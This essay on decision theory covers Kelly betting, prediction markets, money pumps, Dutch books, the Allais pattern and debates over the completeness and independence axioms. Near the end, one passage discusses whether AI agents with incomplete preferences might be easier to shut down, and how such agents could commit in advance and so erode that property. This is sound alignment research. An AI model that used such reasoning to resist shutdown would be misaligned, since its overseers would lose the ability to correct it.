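Demski wrote in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, his 2021 reply to SimonM, that Kelly bettors "sometimes" come out on top. He was summarising *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (2018), by Lo, Orr and Zhang, which he had not read in depth.

The paper's model has two investors and two assets. Each investor keeps a fixed share of their wealth in each asset and cannot borrow or lose everything. One investor takes the other's strategy as given and wants to own as much of their combined wealth as possible. In the numerical example, the risky asset doubles or halves in value with equal probability, and the safe one keeps its value. The Kelly investor keeps half their wealth in each.

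Over an unlimited horizon, the investor whose wealth has the higher expected logarithmic growth ends up with practically all the wealth, and no strategy has a higher growth rate than Kelly's. But for investors who want the largest expected share after a fixed number of periods, the best strategy depends on what the rival does and on who is richer.

Suppose the rival puts everything into the risky asset and there is one period to go. An investor who starts with a tenth of the combined wealth should hold only the safe asset, which gives an expected share of 11.7%, compared with 11.0% for the Kelly portfolio. The poorer investor gains most by being well off when the rival is not. An investor who starts with nine tenths should put about three quarters into the risky asset, closer to the rival's portfolio, because the richer investor has more to lose by differing from the rival. If the rival holds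 the Kelly portfolio, the best response is to hold it too.

Lo and colleagues show that Kelly betting is not always the best way to get ahead by a given date. This is consistent with the claim that Kelly bettors dominate in the long run, but it does not fully test that claim, because returns in the model do not depend on what the investors buy.

### Markets as models of a single agent

Demski treats the market as a place where agents compete and does not model the market itself as an agent. Others have, and Kelly bettors suit such a model well. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study a market where people trade tickets that pay $1 if some event happens. If every trader bets Kelly and takes the price as given, purchases and sales balance at a price equal to the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

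Two traders have $100 each. One gives the event a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.4. At a price of 60 cents, the optimist stakes half their wealth, buying about 83 tickets for $50. The pessimist stakes a third of theirs on the other side, where a ticket costs 40 cents, and also buys about 83, for $33.33. If the event happens, the optimist has $133.33 and the pessimist $66.67, so their shares of the wealth are 2/3 and 1/3. If it does not, the shares are 1/4 and 3/4.

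A Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule, would get the same numbers. Suppose this person thinks it equally likely that the optimist or the pessimist has the right probability. After seeing the event happen, they would raise their confidence in the optimist to

(½ × 0.8) / 0.6 = 2/3

A trader's wealth in the market corresponds to a Bayesian's confidence in a hypothesis. The next time the same question comes up, the price will be about 67 cents, which matches the Bayesian's new forecast, although neither trader has changed their mind.

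Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on the market's log loss that holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. A forecast's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any number of rounds, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For two traders who start with equal wealth, this limit is about 0.69. The exact match with Bayes' rule depends on traders betting Kelly and learning nothing from the price.

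An expected-utility maximizer needs not only beliefs but also preferences that a single utility function can represent. John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* argues that a market lacks such preferences, even though markets are hard to exploit and a coherence argument therefore seems to imply that they maximize some utility function. Wentworth compares a market to a committee in which every member has a veto, so it makes a trade only if no member objects. In the example, the two traders will never agree to return to equal shares after the event, because the optimist would lose money. Nor would they have agreed beforehand simply to give the optimist the extra money. The market therefore has no preference between the two divisions of wealth and stays with the one it already has.

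Such preferences are incomplete, so they violate the first VNM axiom, but they do not lead to a money pump. For the committee to end up where it started with less money, at least one trade would have to leave some member worse off, and that member would veto it.

Wentworth retracted part of this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after an argument with Nate Soares that *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs. The committee cannot be money-pumped, but it can miss gains its members could get by signing a contract. In the essay's example, John and David have to share a pizza. The numbers are their utilities.

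| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. Their vetoes block both offers, so their expected utilities are 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If they agree in advance to give up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises their expected utilities to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

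If the second offer is twice as likely as the first, David can agree to let a coin toss decide whether he gives up his veto. They then have anchovy two thirds of the time, as often as before, and pepperoni as often as they would have had mushroom. *Why Not Subagents?* generalizes this to any case where one option is better than another and the committee has no preference between either of them and some third option. A randomized contract of this kind can then make every member better off. If no such contract is possible, a utility function can represent the committee's preferences.

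Demski presents this as a sketch and lists its weak points. John and David take each offer without thinking about later ones, yet they plan ahead when they sign the contract. They also have to agree on how likely the offers are. Traders in a prediction market disagree about probabilities by definition, so a contract that looks fair to one may look like a bad bet to another. Demski suggests that bets or insurance between the members might solve this problem, but does not work out how.

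## What Dutch books and money pumps show when money is not utility

The money pump argument assumes that the agent values the money it loses. If someone trades pizzas in a circle and ends up with the one they started with, their only loss is a penny. An agent with no use for pennies could keep trading forever without doing worse by its own standards.

The currency in a money pump need not be money. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires only a "souring", a change that makes an outcome certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about without changing anything else. How fast the value of extra units falls doesn't matter either. The job candidate who pays the dean $60 has lost something whether their utility in money is linear or logarithmic. Dutch books require more, because prices directly reveal an agent's beliefs only if its utility is linear in the currency.

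### Armstrong's argument from trade

In a 2009 post on arbitrage that Demski links to, Stuart Armstrong tried to derive linear utility from trade. His example has two contracts on one coin flip, one paying ¥20,000 on heads and the other ¥20,000 on tails. Whoever holds both is certain to get ¥20,000. Each alone is a 50% chance of ¥20,000, so Armstrong argues that they must have the same price, ¥10,000. Anyone who would sell one for ¥9,000 is offering the next trader ¥1,000 of free money.

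Armstrong adds an argument from aggregation, in which someone buys a millionth share in each of a million independent contracts. The bundle pays ¥10,000 give or take about ¥10, so almost anyone would value it at close to ¥10,000. Armstrong concludes that trade pushes an agent towards linear utility, at least for small sums it can trade freely.

The first argument fixes the price of a contract, but not the agent's utility function. Armstrong compares the contracts to a Mini Cooper. If a dealer sells the car for £20,000, even its greatest admirer won't pay £200,000 for it, but the dealer's price doesn't change how much the admirer loves the car. Likewise, a risk-averse agent that knows a contract's market price can trade at that price and stay risk-averse.

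One of Armstrong's readers suspected that an agent could value the second contract differently once it held the first, but had not calculated the prices. A log bettor with ¥20,000 will pay up to ¥7,639 for the heads contract. Once it holds that contract, it will pay up to ¥12,361 for the tails contract, which now removes risk instead of adding it. The two prices add up to exactly ¥20,000, so nobody can make a sure profit by selling it the pair.

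Contracts on equally likely events may also sell for different prices. Another reader gave the example of weather that is good or bad for everyone at once. Suppose everybody has logarithmic utility and will have ¥20,000 after a sunny summer or ¥10,000 after a rainy one, with equal probability. An extra yen is worth twice as much if it rains, so, ignoring interest, a contract that pays ¥100 for rain will sell for about ¥67, and one that pays ¥100 for sun will sell for about ¥33. Armstrong replied that traders could spread such risks over many years or places, but granted that they would need a reasonable time scale, roughly independent risks and correct probabilities.

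A commenter on Demski's essay arrived at similar conditions. The risk must be small compared with the whole market and nearly independent of it, and there must be very many traders whose utility is linear in small amounts. Demski agreed that "those arguments are weak" and admitted he had only half noticed the point about independence. The condition on traders is easy to meet because a log bettor's utility is almost linear when the stakes are small, but this also means the argument cannot show that an agent's utility is linear rather than logarithmic.

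### Utility as whatever the arguments work for

Demski answers that utility is by definition the quantity for which Dutch book and money pump arguments succeed. This is a sound defence of the Kelly bettor. The arguments are compatible with logarithmic utility and with many other utility functions.

The definition is less satisfying as a reason to trust the arguments about utility, because a quantity of the required kind exists only if the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. It therefore replaces the original question with why an agent should obey those axioms, which it does not help answer.

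A definition this flexible may also explain very little. If theorists can redescribe outcomes as well as rescale money, they can fit a utility function to any behaviour. The person who trades pizzas in a circle might count a mushroom pizza after three swaps as a different outcome from the same pizza before any swaps. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. The theory then rules out some behaviour, but people can disagree about which differences it is rational to care about.

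If the outcomes are just sums of money, the axioms forbid more than Demski's essay suggests. Demski describes them as ruling out only extreme attitudes to risk, in which a gamble between A and B is worth more than both prizes or less than both. The independence axiom also forbids a much more ordinary pattern of choices, named after the economist Maurice Allais. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simplified version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

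| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people prefer A in the first choice and B in the second. Neither preference puts a gamble outside the range of its prizes. But the second choice is just a 50% chance of facing the first, so independence requires the same answer to both. Give $0 a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of v. Then

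A over B in the first choice: 1 > 0.9v, so v < 1.11

B over A in the second choice: 0.45v > 0.5, so v > 1.11

No rescaling of money satisfies both. Logarithmic utility does not produce the pattern, because a log bettor that owns more than about 50 cents takes the $5 million gamble each time.

Yudkowsky turns the pattern into a money pump. A switch is set to A, and a coin flip will decide whether the agent gets nothing or gets the option the switch shows from the first choice. Before the flip, the agent faces the second choice, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If it wins the flip, it faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, leaving it two cents poorer than if it had never touched the switch.

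This pump is less damaging than the dean's. In *Money pumping*, Armstrong calls a pump strong if it returns the agent to its starting position, so that the exploiter can repeat it until the agent's money runs out. In a weak pump, lotteries may resolve along the way, and the agent ends up where it would have been without trading, minus what it paid. Agents that violate independence are exposed only to weak pumps. Armstrong's *In conclusion* (2009) still recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions, but holds that money pumps don't constrain choices about rare, extreme gambles that an agent will never meet often enough to be exploited.

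### Rabin's theorem

A commenter on Demski's essay raised a different problem, citing a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who refuse small bets. Suppose someone whose utility function is concave turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $125 whenever their wealth is below $100,000. Then, with wealth of $90,000, they must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $600 or gain $36 billion.

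The theorem works because each refusal limits how much extra money can be worth. If the next $125 is worth no more than the last $100, then the average dollar in each $125 stretch of wealth is worth at most four fifths of the average dollar in the stretch before. There are 80 such stretches between $90,000 and $100,000, so by the end an extra dollar is worth at most about a fifty-millionth of what it was at the start, and later dollars are worth no more than that. By the same reasoning, each dollar of the $600 loss is worth more than the one before.

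Many people would refuse the small bet and readily accept the large one. If they would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth up to $100,000, no concave utility function of wealth describes them. Another commenter thought this condition limited the theorem's practical importance, since people might well accept the small bet if they were richer. The theorem does not count against Kelly betting, because a log bettor accepts the $100 bet whenever it has more than $500.

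Demski thought people might refuse the bets only because small bets are not worth the effort. A casino takes small favourable bets all day because it has a system for doing so, and a professional trader would write a script to accept them up to the Kelly limit. Someone without such a system might reasonably ignore any gain in expected utility worth less than about $20. The $100 bet has an expected gain of $12.50, which is below that threshold. Demski did not dispute that people fail to maximize expected utility, but he disputed that the refusals were good evidence of it.

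### Agents that have no money

Yudkowsky wrote his essay with advanced AI in mind. He claims that if an agent does not visibly waste things it wants, observers will be able to describe its behaviour in terms of probabilities and utilities, whatever is going on inside it. A powerful AI might still go in circles on problems too hard for it to solve, but people would probably not notice either. Yudkowsky names the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility, and does not present the essay's examples as proofs.

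In one of these examples, a hospital administrator has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each cost $100,000 and save three lives, he gives up the chance to save 30 people with the same money. To avoid such waste, he has to spend as though every life had the same price, at least when the options are small compared with his budget. Money has no value to him in itself, so it makes no sense to ask whether his utility is linear in it. He can still use it to compare his choices because he has a limited amount and can spend it on any of them. The example helps with Demski's question by showing how an argument stated in money can be about something else, but it involves no uncertainty, so it doesn't support independence.

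John Wentworth calls money in this role a "measuring stick of utility". A measuring stick has to be something the agent always wants more of, other things being equal, and it must be possible to add amounts of it together. Without a measuring stick, the claim that an agent maximizes utility is trivial, since even a rock maximizes some function that rewards sitting still. If an agent spends $3 trading anchovy pizza for pepperoni, pepperoni for mushroom, and mushroom for anchovy again, either it has no utility function over toppings or it does not always want more money.

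For an AI that has no money, energy might take its place, because energy is useful for almost any goal. But Wentworth wants a general method, a program that could find the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. Wentworth leaves open what that program would be, and without an answer it is hard to say what counts as waste for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the theorems cited in coherence arguments don't show what people claim, which is that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another available strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, and Dutch books constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.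 The rest of the case depends on money-pump arguments, whose premises can also be disputed.

Thornley's main target is the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to either one. The agent is not indifferent, because if it were, it would prefer whichever option came with the extra dollar. Its preferences allow it to swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, but they do not require either trade. It can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Since Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume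 completeness, they would not apply to such an agent either.

Thornley leaves open whether future AI systems will maximize expected utility, since there may be other reasons to expect that they will. Incomplete preferences are of practical interest because agents that have them might be easier to shut down.

One critic replied that every theorem has premises, and that listing completeness among them would repair the usual claim. The main reply, *Why Not Subagents?*, was partly a response to Thornley's shutdown proposal. If agents gain by committing in advance to fill the gaps in their preferences, as John and David do with their pizza contract, AI designers cannot rely on the gaps to last. But a later critic pointed out that an agent with a different rule for choosing over time can avoid dominated strategies and keep its incomplete preferences.

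### The 2026 dispute over independence

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong essay, argues against a different axiom, independence. It starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each step, considers only what can still happen. The essay proposes keeping the first condition and giving up the second, so that an agent chooses the best plan as a whole and then sticks to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

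In Yudkowsky's example, a resolute agent pays a penny to move the switch to B and refuses to pay to move it back. It ends up with the gamble it wanted beforehand, so the money pump fails.

Thornley answered with an objection from Gustafsson. After the coin flip, the agent prefers the certain million. If it keeps to its plan, it acts against its own preference. If its preference has changed to match the plan, it no longer has the preferences that resolute choice was supposed to defend. The essay's author replied that an agent can have a single, unchanging preference about its whole path through life. Another commenter was not persuaded, since an expected-utility maximizer also sticks to its plans. To show that such an agent differs from an expected-utility maximizer, the author would need an example where it follows a plan that it would reject if it reconsidered from scratch. The essay does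 not give one.

The essay first offered foresight as another way to avoid money pumps, but Thornley pointed out that it does not always work, and the author accepted the correction. Suppose the switch is already at B. An agent with the Allais pattern foresees that it will want to move the switch to A after the flip, so it would pay a penny now to lock it there at B, even though it could have had B for free by leaving the switch alone.

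The essay also defends the Allais pattern. In its version, both options in the first choice share an 89% chance of €1 million. For the remaining 11%, one option also pays €1 million, while the other usually pays €5 million but occasionally nothing. The second choice is the same except that the shared 89% pays nothing. The essay argues that a large safety net makes it reasonable to take more risk. A commenter noticed that people do the reverse, playing safe when they have the net and gambling when they don't. Thornley suggested that they might dread the disappointment of missing a nearly certain million, which would make winning nothing in the first choice a different outcome from winning nothing in the second and leave independence intact. The author objected that this defence could be used to excuse any behaviour. Another reader proposed a test in which the money goes to a charity and the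 chooser never learns the result, but nobody in the discussion knew of a study that had tried it.

Demski claims that Ole Peters's growth-rate maximizer violates independence because it switches between logarithmic and linear values for money as the type of bet changes. A commenter replied that an agent maximizing expected log wealth also makes the Kelly bets, and satisfies independence by construction. This agent's best action changes with the type of bet, but its preferences over final wealth stay the same.

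The author answered that the two agents differ when gains are additive, meaning that the stakes do not depend on wealth. Suppose each agent has $100 and can flip a coin to win $60 or lose $50. The growth-rate maximizer accepts because the average gain is $5. The log bettor refuses because it values taking the flip the same as having about $89 for certain. The commenter thought the log bettor was wiser to avoid such large risks, and that the two would behave alike when the stakes were small. The example may count against Peters's theory as an expected-utility theory, but it does not count against the Kelly bettor with logarithmic utility, who keeps the same utility function in both games and never violates independence.

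The AI researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether, in a free market with many kinds of smart AI agents, those that obey the independence axiom would gradually gain more of the resources. One reply was that the answer depends on how success is measured, since agents that maximize expected resources will do best if success means expected resources. Another reader suggested adding up the probabilities of all the worlds in which the most powerful agents obey the axiom. Nobody worked out the answer. Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem does not settle the question, because the traders it compares all maximize expected utility. Their 1992 result also covers other investment rules, and the rule that does best, maximizing expected log wealth, obeys independence. But its advantage is among traders who save at the same rate, and other rules that obey independence do not share it.
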